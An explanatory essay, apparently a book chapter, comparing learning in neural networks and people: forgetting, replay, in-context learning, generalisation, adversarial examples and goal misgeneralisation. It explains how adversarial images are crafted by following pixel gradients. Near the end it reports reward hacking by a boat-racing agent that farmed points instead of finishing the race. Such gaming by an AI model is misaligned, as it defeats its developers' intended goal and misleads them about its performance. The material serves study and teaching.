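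*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to the book, suggests that training is closer to breeding animals than to natural selection. A breeder has a purpose, looks at the results and chooses again, much as a developer does. Herding dogs are a mixed precedent. Breeders produced dogs that round up sheep and respond to commands, but a collie kept as a pet may also try to round up children or cars. Breeding is still much less precise than training, because a breeder can choose the parents but can't adjust the offspring's synapses the way training adjusts a network's weights.

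Pope thinks that how people learn during their lives is a better guide to AI than evolution is, though he considers evolution a very poor guide. The comparison with human learning doesn't clearly favour either side, since a parent who punishes lying may raise an honest child or one who has learned not to get caught.

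## Can a network keep learning without forgetting, as people do?

People learn throughout their lives and usually keep most of what they already knew. Language model developers, however, normally freeze a model's weights after training, partly because training a network on something new can destroy what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### How new learning destroys old

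A network with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the output should be 0.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The inputs in task A are equal, so both weights rise from 0 to 0.5, where the output is correct. Training on task B alone then lowers the first weight to 0 but leaves the second at 0.5, because the second weight's input in task B is 0. As a result, the output for task A falls to 0.5.

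| Training | First weight | Second weight | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, then ten rounds of B and A in turn | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.03 |

Any two weights that add up to 1 solve task A. Training on A alone does not favor 0 and 1, the only pair that also solves task B. When examples of the two tasks alternate, with a step size of 0.5, each round reduces the first weight by a quarter of its value and adds the same amount to the second, moving the pair toward 0 and 1. The network could therefore solve both tasks with one pair of weights, and it lost A only because training on B included no examples of A.

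Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 using simple arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a network on 17 sums involving the number 1, such as 1 + 7, until it got them all right. They then trained it on 17 sums involving 2. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

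People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal". As they then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, they gradually forgot the first pairs. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task more like this one, it again forgot abruptly.

A network can retain traces of a skill it has lost. In the two-weight network, the output for A is still halfway to its target after training on B, so relearning A starts with half the original error. French reports that networks which seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, though later work found cases of more complete forgetting.

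Networks forget because they use the same weights for different things they learn, whereas MENACE keeps a separate matchbox for each position. Early remedies reduced this sharing. French's method made a few hidden units respond more strongly to each input and the rest more weakly, so that new learning disturbed fewer of the weights behind old learning. This worked as long as there weren't too many patterns to learn, but the networks tended to generalise less well and to be worse at telling inputs apart. According to *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, the early methods helped in specific cases but didn't solve the general problem.

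Broad early training can also help. In some experiments that French describes, researchers first trained a network on random examples from a highly regular subject. Learning new examples later caused no catastrophic forgetting, because they closely resembled the old ones. This may be part of why developers can fine-tune a pretrained language model without erasing its grammar, although the experiments used much smaller networks and simpler material.

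### A fast memory that trains a slow one

If the brain also stores knowledge in shared connections, something must protect that knowledge from new learning. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed an explanation based partly on patients with brain damage. In one patient, known as H.M., surgeons had removed large parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain. Afterwards he had great difficulty forming lasting memories of events, and he had lost many memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His intellect and older memories seemed intact. Patients like him can still learn some skills through practice, such as tracing a figure while watching it in a mirror.

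Experiments on rats showed a similar pattern. Damage to the hippocampus within a day of an experience wiped out the memory of it, but later damage did much less harm. Ordinary fading can't explain this, because it would make older memories weaker than recent ones. Something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus in the days after the event.

McClelland and colleagues argued that the brain has two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly, as a compressed pattern of activity in a small share of its neurons. These patterns overlap little, so storing one does little damage to the others, much as in French's remedy. The neocortex learns slowly and uses the same connections for many purposes. When the hippocampus recalls a pattern, it reinstates the matching activity in the cortex, where connections change a little each time. McClelland and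 Goddard (1996), in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe the hippocampus as replaying episodes to the cortex, mixed with new experience.

Suppose the hippocampus replays a memory five times a day, and each replay closes 2% of the gap between what the cortex has stored and the full memory. The cortex will hold about 10% of the memory after one day and about 87% after 20 days. Losing the hippocampus would destroy most of a memory from yesterday but spare most of one from three weeks ago. In people the process can apparently take much longer, since some patients with severe damage have lost memories from 15 years before the damage.

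Slow learning also helps the cortex discover what different experiences have in common. McClelland and colleagues illustrated this by training a small network on a mixture of facts about living things, such as that a robin can fly, repeating the whole mixture 500 times. The network first learned to represent plants differently from animals, and later trees from flowers and birds from fish. Children's concepts also develop from broad distinctions to finer ones. When the researchers then taught the network what kind of thing a sparrow is, mixed in with the old facts, it also correctly answered other questions about sparrows, such as what they can do.

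### The evidence from sleep

Recordings from animals support the idea of replay. As a rat explores, place cells in its hippocampus become active one after another along its route. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes how these patterns repeat at higher speed during rest and sleep. Recordings alone can't show that memory depends on this repetition, so in 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical stimulation to interrupt the brief bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay while rats slept after training in a maze. These rats learned the maze more slowly than others that received the same stimulation at different moments.

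The evidence from people is less direct. In 2007 Nicolas Dumay and Gareth Gaskell reported teaching people made-up words that closely resembled real ones. When people listened to speech, the new words competed with the real ones after 12 hours that included a night's sleep, but not after 12 hours awake. The new words had apparently joined the ordinary vocabulary overnight.

This fits the theory of two systems. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* notes that if a network has already learned many words, training it on a single new one would overwrite old words that use the same weights. People can learn a new word quickly and keep the old ones, so they probably don't rely on such a network alone. *A complementary systems account of word learning* adds that a network can take in new words safely only if training mixes them with old ones, as replay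 would do. But sleep might help in other ways, such as by protecting new memories from competition with fresh experience.

Researchers also disagree about how completely the cortex takes over. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* discusses a rival account, multiple trace theory, in which each act of remembering stores another trace in the hippocampus. On this view, some memories depend on the hippocampus for life. The cortex can take in new memories quickly when they fit what a person or animal already knows. Similarly, in the experiments with highly regular subjects, new material did little harm to a network already trained on similar examples.

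Even animals with a hippocampus can forget abruptly. In one experiment that French describes, rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. Going back to 40 took as long as the change from 40 to 8, as if nothing remained of the first lesson. Other rats that learned both intervals during the same period could later switch rapidly between them. French notes that a simple network would behave almost exactly this way, and the rats' results match those of the two-weight network. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* found that when people learned a movement task, it only sometimes undid their learning of an earlier one, which suggests that movement skills also need time to become stable.

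Engineers can give networks a form of replay by storing old examples and mixing them into later training. For example, the networks that learned from the speech in children's homes trained again on a sample of earlier speech after each new day. In the design by Dupoux and colleagues, System M would itself determine when to use replay.

### Learning without changing the weights

Language models have a temporary kind of learning that avoids the problem of forgetting. In in-context learning, a model adapts to examples or instructions in its current input while its weights stay fixed. Training produces the lasting kind, called in-weight learning. *Brain-AI convergence* explains that a model's attention mechanism carries information from the instructions through the whole network, so the model responds to later input as if it had been retrained. GPT-3's developers had not expected this ability,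 which the model acquired just by learning to predict the next word.

A small transformer shows how in-context learning can work. Suppose the input lists "katze: cat" and "hund: dog", then ends with "katze:". One part of the network attaches information about each foreign word to its translation. Another part uses that information to find the translation of "katze" and copy it. The network can do this without any earlier experience of German, as long as it has learned to match a word with its earlier appearance in the input.

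*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) compared this kind of learning in small transformers and 530 people. Participants saw a picture in the middle of a ring of pictures and numbers, and had to choose the right number. They could memorise the number for each picture or discover a rule, which was to find the same picture in the ring and take the number three places further round. Tests with new pictures showed who had learned the rule. In the memory test, a familiar picture appeared in the middle but not in the ring, so participants could not use the rule.

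What people learned depended on how often each picture appeared in training. The table shows their average scores. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Training | Test of the rule | Test of memory |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 86% | 7% |
| One picture in about 92% of trials | 17% | 97% |

The transformers followed the same pattern, scoring close to 100% on one test and close to chance on the other. When half the training was varied and half repetitive, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 networks did well on both tests. Mouse movements suggested that people also applied the rule by searching for a match and then finding its number. But they looked up only the number they needed, while the network linked every picture to its number at once.

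People and networks differed when the researchers separated the two halves of the training. People who saw the varied material first did better on the rule than people who saw it last, and no worse on memory. The networks failed to master both strategies in either order, because the second half of training erased what they had learned in the first. In-context learning is therefore vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting. Using context doesn't change a network's weights, but the network learns how to use context through training, and later training can remove that ability. The main experiments used transformers with only two layers, and Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn that size and pretraining may change the result.

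### Why the best order of practice varies

Teachers can arrange practice in blocks, with all the examples of one kind together, or interleave the kinds. In some experiments people learn better from blocks, and in others from interleaving. Blocks seem to work better when a simple rule separates the categories. For example, if short lines belong to category A and long lines to B, seeing the short ones together makes the rule easier to notice. When the category depends on length and slope combined, so that no simple rule works, people do slightly better with interleaved examples.

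In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) asked whether a single network could show both effects. They began with a network that could learn only by changing its weights. It did better with interleaved practice on both kinds of problem, because training on a block of B examples made it forget A.

The researchers then trained a network on 12,000 short problems, each with its own simple rule and with its examples grouped in blocks. After training, the network could solve new problems of this kind from the examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Ellie Pavlick, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Humans and AI Share Similar Learning Strategies*, compared this to learning board games, where the first takes a while to understand but someone learning their hundredth picks up the rules quickly.

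When Russin and colleagues let this network change its weights as well, it reproduced both human effects. If a problem had a simple rule, the network inferred the rule from the input and made few errors. Because the gradient is proportional to the error, the weights hardly changed and the network forgot little. Without a simple rule, the network made many errors, which caused large weight changes, and blocked practice then led to forgetting as before.

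A second task tested whether learners could combine what they knew. In an earlier study, people learned the positions of coloured animals on a grid, where the colour might set the column and the animal the row. Someone who knows the column for blue and the row for alligators can place a blue alligator without having seen one. People practised with 9 of the 25 combinations. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people could work out the others, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved practice. The network that learned only through its weights failed on new combinations, but the one that could also learn in context succeeded, and did better with blocked examples. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, showed the same pattern when the researchers put the nine examples in their input.

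The network retained less when it learned quickly. Russin and colleagues made the examples in the input harder to use by randomly blocking the network's attention to some of them. The network then took longer to learn and made more errors, but it remembered more when the researchers later removed the examples. Similarly, studies have found that people who have to keep more items in mind while learning take longer but retain more, and brain recordings show stronger responses to their errors. A network that is right from the start has no errors to learn from, much as dopamine neurons keep firing at their usual rate when a reward is fully expected.

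The network matches the direction of these human effects better than their size. Blocked practice made it forget dramatically on problems without a simple rule, while the human advantage for interleaving is modest. Russin and colleagues compared their networks with earlier studies and did not test people themselves, so their prediction that people would learn a tilted version of the grid better from interleaved practice still needs to be tested. Further tests also confirmed that the networks' advantage for blocked practice depended on the training problems the researchers had chosen. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are better evidence because nobody designed their training text to produce this effect. The researchers suspect it arises because human writing tends to keep related examples together, but they don't know.

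### Can a released model learn on the job?

A language model in use is a little like the amnesia patient H.M. It retains what it learned in training and can follow the current conversation, but by itself it keeps nothing from that conversation afterwards. Developers make up for this with longer inputs, written notes, search tools and further training.

Some models now accept about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. People in the home of Coral, the child whose household speech was used to train a network, spoke about 10 million words a year, so one input could hold about 27 days of their talk. A model can still use a correction from the start of such an input when it reaches the end. But longer inputs take more computation, and programs often shorten them. This can cause problems, as it did for the agent in Mehta and Datta's experiment that lost its older messages.

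An agent can keep information after a conversation ends by writing it to a file. For example, it can note that a certain test always fails on Mondays, and software can place the file in its input the next time it works on the project. Retrieval makes it possible to use collections too large to fit in the input. A program searches stored documents or past conversations for passages related to the current request, then adds the closest matches to what the model reads.

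Retrieval resembles the hippocampus in bringing back a whole episode from a fragment. In theory, the cortex also learns a little each time the hippocampus recalls something, whereas a model can retrieve the same passage repeatedly without any change to its weights. Retrieval helps a model much as a notebook would have helped the amnesic patient H.M. with names and appointments. But patients like him can also improve at mirror tracing without remembering the practice, and a model with fixed weights has no equivalent of this learning.

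Notes are also limited to what someone can put into words. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, from implicit ones, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. They propose that people apply explicit norms in context, with help from the hippocampus, and learn implicit ones in the cortex through experience. A file could give a model a newspaper's spelling rules, but an experienced editor's sense of what will bore readers is much harder to write down.

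Further training could give a model such knowledge, and developers do release retrained models. In 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor said it was releasing new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, trained on whether users accepted its suggestions. The model kept learning from real work after its release, but it learned from the combined choices of many programmers and did not learn the details of one programmer's project as a new colleague would.

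Patel, who interviewed Sutton and Karpathy, argued in 2025 that language models' inability to learn on the job was a major obstacle to using them in place of employees. An employee may be of little use at first but improves over months of feedback, while a model starts each session with the same abilities. The strongest evidence against a broad version of this claim is GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. To do well, it had to discover each game's rules by playing and then apply them, which is learning on the job in the ordinary sense.

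But a game is much shorter than a job, and the test doesn't show whether learning from one game would make a model better at its work six months later. Patel's claim is wrong about learning within a task but more convincing about lasting skill, although notes and retrieval can carry many facts and instructions between sessions.

Developers would have reasons to limit learning after release even if networks never forgot. An update meant for one purpose can affect others, so it needs broad testing. For example, OpenAI's reward for a playful style spread mentions of goblins to conversations where nobody had asked for that style. If each customer's copy learned separately, developers would have to test a different model for each customer. Training one central model avoids this and gives every copy the new skill at once, which no human workforce can do.

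## Do networks and people generalise in the same way?

Even a learner that never forgets what it was taught has to apply it to new cases, which researchers call generalisation. The training examples alone never determine how to do this, because many different rules can fit them.

### How equal scores can hide different rules

Suppose a network has to tell cats from elephants using two numbers, one for shape and one for texture. Every cat in training has a shape of 1 and a texture of 3, and every elephant has −1 and −3. The texture numbers are larger in magnitude because fur or skin fills much of the picture. The network has one weight for each number, and a positive output means "cat".

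A learner with a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on texture gets every training picture right. Gradient descent finds a different solution, with weights of 0.1 on shape and 0.3 on texture. Both weights start at 0, and the texture weight grows three times as fast because the texture input is three times as large.

| Picture | Shape | Texture | Output using shape only | Output after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
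| Cat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Elephant | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Cat's shape with elephant's skin | 1 | −3 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Cat's shape with no texture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

No test made of ordinary pictures can tell these two learners apart, but a cat with an elephant's skin separates them at once.

Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works in training but fails when conditions change. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on scans from other hospitals. The networks could identify which hospital a scan came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the source of a scan was a clue to the diagnosis. Animals also take shortcuts. In one well-known case, rats that seemed to be navigating a maze by the colour of its walls were using the smell of the paint.

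### Shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin to compare people with four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. Under the same measure, a network called ResNet-50 matched the shape 22% of the time, and the other three networks did so between 17% and 43% of the time.

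The training photographs made this shortcut possible. A network limited to patches nine pixels wide, too small to show an object's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every training picture with that of a randomly chosen painting. When trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network scored 10% and ResNet-50 scored 79%. ResNet-50's share of shape choices on the conflict pictures also rose from 22% to 81%, so the same design could learn to prefer either texture or shape.

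Larger networks trained on more varied pictures came closer to people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a shape preference of 87% for ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion weights, and 99% for the picture generator Imagen. Other researchers had suggested that Imagen resembled people because it had learned to generate pictures instead of only labelling them. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures given to another network, its shape preference rose from 60% to 96% without retraining.

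People in these experiments saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and at that speed the eye and the early visual system pass on little fine detail. Part of the difference between people and networks therefore came from the visual information each received. Training can also make networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this effect when language helped to guide training, though the test used small images.

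The score has weaknesses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that it counts only answers that match one of the cues, so a network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also found that many of the original pictures were hard for anyone to recognise, such as a keyboard almost hidden by elephant-skin texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), background texture also affects the score.

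Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. After they smoothed away texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall outline. With 36 squares, which also break up smaller parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A newer training method raised the network's figure to 62%.

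These results contradict the original experiment less directly than the two titles suggest. The network in the table above follows texture when the cues conflict but still gives the right answer when texture is missing, so it favours texture without needing it. Burgert and colleagues' results do show that the older network depended heavily on small parts of an object, which the term "texture bias" describes poorly.

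### Changes that people hardly notice

Another test alters a picture so slightly that people see no important difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that such changes could make a network give almost any wrong answer, and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker calculates a gradient, as in training, but for the picture's pixels instead of the network's weights. The gradient shows how each pixel affects the output, and the attacker changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. A picture made to fool one network often fools others, including some trained on different examples.

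*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced networks' weakness against adversarial examples to the way they add up their inputs. Suppose a unit receives 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01.

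Researchers disagree about whether people have a similar weakness. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes the "crocodile conjecture", that no tiny change could make someone see a picture of bananas as a crocodile, or as any other object chosen in advance. But *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found in an experiment that altered pictures influenced people who saw them only briefly.

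Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same picture, for example one altered so that networks would classify it as a cat and the other as a truck, and asked which looked more like a cat. People's choices matched the networks' classifications about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. This suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity to the changes. But the people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, whereas a network may confidently label an altered picture of an elephant as a clock.

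Developers can also train networks to resist these attacks by including altered pictures in the training data. Small changes calculated to fool these networks affect people much more than changes calculated to fool ordinary ones. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that such changes can strongly alter what people see, in the intended direction. This is evidence against the crocodile conjecture, although it doesn't show that every picture can be made to look like every other object.

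Some pictures altered to fool a network no longer show what their label says, so it is fairer to compare a network's score on them with people's than with 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly labelled 74% of altered pictures from a standard set of small images. The best networks score almost 100% on the unaltered versions. People labelled about 90% of such altered pictures correctly, 16 points more than the network. The researchers estimated that matching people just by making networks and datasets larger would take 25,000 advanced processors about 3,000 years.

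Researchers still study such attacks on language models that accept images. In one test from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), two models whose image-processing parts were more resistant to attack were 10 to 12% more accurate on altered pictures than their closest competitors.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

Two learners with the same score may fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. Error consistency measures how often they are both right or both wrong, after allowing for chance:

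error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two learners are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts.

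Wolff and colleagues give these figures for pictures distorted in ways such as added noise or altered colours:

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP | 78% | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred input | 72% | 0.37 |

The most accurate network in the table resembles people least. This is partly unavoidable, because a network that is right where people are wrong must disagree with them. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that worked best on this same test, so the result might exaggerate the benefit of blurring. But a filter based on separate measurements of human vision did almost as well, with a score of 0.365.

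Small differences between networks in how closely they agree with people mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated earlier results with margins of error and found that the margins for individual models overlapped. People still clearly agreed with one another more than with the models.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by grouping distortions according to how much they lowered human accuracy. Overall, no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, although models trained on both pictures and language were most consistently the closest. On moderately difficult pictures, several models gave the same wrong answers as people almost as often as other people did.

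The choice of pictures can also create a difference between people and machines. In a 2016 study, researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last crop lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points on average, but machines' accuracy by only 14. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later study that used machines to choose the crops, in which the machine's accuracy dropped more sharply than people's. Pictures at the limit of what people can recognise are unlikely to be at the limit for machines, and vice versa.

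### Combining what one knows

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because both use the same parts and the same rule for combining them. A system that works with symbols has this ability by design, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to have it. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that what they called "a sort of statistical modeling" would produce it.

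Early experiments supported them. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow simple commands. The networks learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", but almost always failed at "jump twice".

Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a different kind of training largely solved the problem. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each with its own miniature language. For example, "lug" might mean a blue circle, "lug fep" three blue circles and "wif" a green circle, and the network had to work out what "wif fep" meant. The meanings changed from task to task, so the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to learn how to combine whatever words it was given.

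When 25 people tried such a task, they gave the expected answer about 81% of the time. The network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes, such as translating each word into a single circle. But it failed when the answers had to be longer than any in its training data, although understanding the rule should have been enough to produce them.

This result shows that an ordinary network can learn to combine words systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the architecture to guarantee this ability, but here it came from training tasks designed to require it. People may also owe some of their ability to experience, since children hear the same words in many combinations, but children don't practise on thousands of miniature languages as the network did.

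*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines when networks learn a general rule and when they memorise. In one experiment, a network saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next colour. Suppose every urn in training is either 90% or 10% red, and a new urn produces 60 red balls in 100 draws. A learner that has memorised the training urns will conclude that this is a 90% urn and predict a 90% chance of red, while a learner with a general rule will predict about 60%.

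Networks trained on a few urns behaved like the first learner, and networks trained on many behaved like the second. With numbers in between, a network often started with the general rule and switched to memorising later in training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising predicts the training urns better, but it is a more complex solution, so it takes more training before the added accuracy outweighs the complexity.

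### Two ways to put things in order

People may also have more than one way of drawing the same conclusion. Most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster. But if they hear that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they may have to work through the steps to compare Leo with Zoe. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of inference geometric, because the learner compares positions on a remembered scale, and the second algebraic.

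The two methods should produce opposite patterns of errors. On a slightly imprecise mental scale, items that are far apart are easier to compare than neighbours. Step-by-step reasoning is more likely to fail on items that are far apart, because it needs more steps to connect them. If each step is 95% reliable, two steps succeed about 90% of the time and six steps about 74%.

In one study, researchers taught 40 people the order of seven items. When tested on these items, people did better the further apart the items were in the order. When given statements about the order of unfamiliar items, they did worse and took longer as the distance grew. Language models showed the same contrast. They did better as the distance grew on facts such as which country has more people, but accuracy on unfamiliar orderings fell with distance in 15 of 18 models.

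Prior knowledge can interfere with reasoning in both people and language models. People made more mistakes when statements about animals' weights didn't match the real order. In 81 of 110 tests, language models answering directly did better when the statements matched the real order than when they reversed it. Having the models write out their reasoning improved their answers to the reversed problems in 98 of the 110 tests.

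Similar error patterns are fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any learner that represents rank imprecisely should find items easier to compare when they are further apart in the order. Even pigeons can draw inferences of this kind from learned pairs. Russin and colleagues removed the part of a network's internal activity that represented rank, which harmed its answers about familiar items but not its step-by-step reasoning. Disabling the parts that looked up the given statements had roughly the opposite effect. Evidence for a similar separation in people is more limited, but it includes a study in which patients with frontal brain damage could not put names in order from scrambled statements.

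At least on ordering problems, both people and language models can use remembered associations or work through the steps, which complicates a popular contrast between people who reason and machines that associate. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), as quoted by the education writer Downes (2025), describes "fundamentally different reasoning paradigms", in which people use causal models and deep learning uses associations. Downes objects that much of the paper's argument concerns older kinds of machine learning.

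### A model of human choices

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model to behave like the people in psychology experiments. They collected more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments and wrote each session out in plain English. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights to predict each choice. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as rewriting a task about spaceships to involve magic carpets.

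Critics questioned whether this made Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. They also prompted it to give a reaction time of one millisecond. A model can therefore predict human choices in many experiments without the limits that shape human thought.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced Centaur's instructions with an order to pick a particular option, and found that it could still predict people's original choices fairly well. A model that understood the new instructions would have followed them. Centaur may instead have relied on the person's earlier choices, which each transcript includes. Someone who has chosen the left-hand option in nine of the last ten rounds will probably choose it again, whatever the task is about.

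Centaur can help psychologists even if it works nothing like a mind. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simpler theory missed, and used them to improve the theory. This requires Centaur's predictions to be accurate, but Centaur doesn't have to reach them the way people reach their choices.

### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expected the second to have the better career and said that today's models are like the first, but even more extreme. He suspected that developers design training tasks to resemble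 the tests they want their models to do well on, which would help explain why models score highly on tests but make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

The comparison describes a real worry, but it doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of talent. A student who does almost as well after 100 hours as another does after 10,000 was probably more able to begin with, so her later success would not show that long practice made the other student's skills narrow.

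A better test would measure transfer, or how much training on one task improves performance on another. Suppose training raises a model's score in programming contests from 40 to 90 and its score at maintaining a large program from 30 to 35. Dividing the second gain by the first gives a transfer of 5/50, or 0.1. If a person's scores rise from 40 to 60 and from 30 to 40, their transfer is 10/20, or 0.5. Researchers would have to teach both learners the same new skill and make sure neither had practised the second task before. This is difficult with a model trained on much of the internet or an adult who has spent years solving problems.

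Existing results cover only parts of this test. In *OMEGA* and *Select and Improve*, skills that models had learned separately often failed to carry over to problems that combined them, as Sutskever would expect. But neither study compared the models with people given the same training.

GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can handle some new tasks, but it doesn't show how much training on similar puzzles helped or whether skill at these games carries over to anything else. Sutskever called the difference between models and people "super obvious", but finding out how large it is requires measuring transfer in both.

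## Do networks and people learn what their teachers intended?

A learner can apply its skills well in new situations and still pursue a goal its teacher never intended. One cause is a faulty reward, as when a school wants students to understand a subject but gives marks for memorised dates. The other cause is harder to notice, because the reward is right but the learner acquires a different goal that also earned the reward during training.

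In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished these failures by how the learner scores on the reward that trained it. A learner with a faulty reward still scores well while doing something unintended, but one with the wrong goal scores badly in the new situation.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The developers wanted it to finish the race, but its reward was the game's points, which it got for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the developer wanted.

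Organisations make the same mistake with people. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 paper, collects such cases. One insurance company counted complaints and returned cheques to judge how accurately its staff paid surgical claims. Customers complained when they were underpaid but seldom when they were overpaid. Suppose a careful clerk handles 100 unclear claims, underpays five, overpays five and gets the rest right. The underpayments may bring five complaints, whereas a clerk who always pays the higher amount will get none. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

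Kerr uses illustrative cases rather than experiments, and some are weak evidence that the reward caused the behaviour. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person unable to manage their own affairs and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. But people probably start such proceedings mainly when someone is seriously impaired, so the proportion might have been high even with equal fees.

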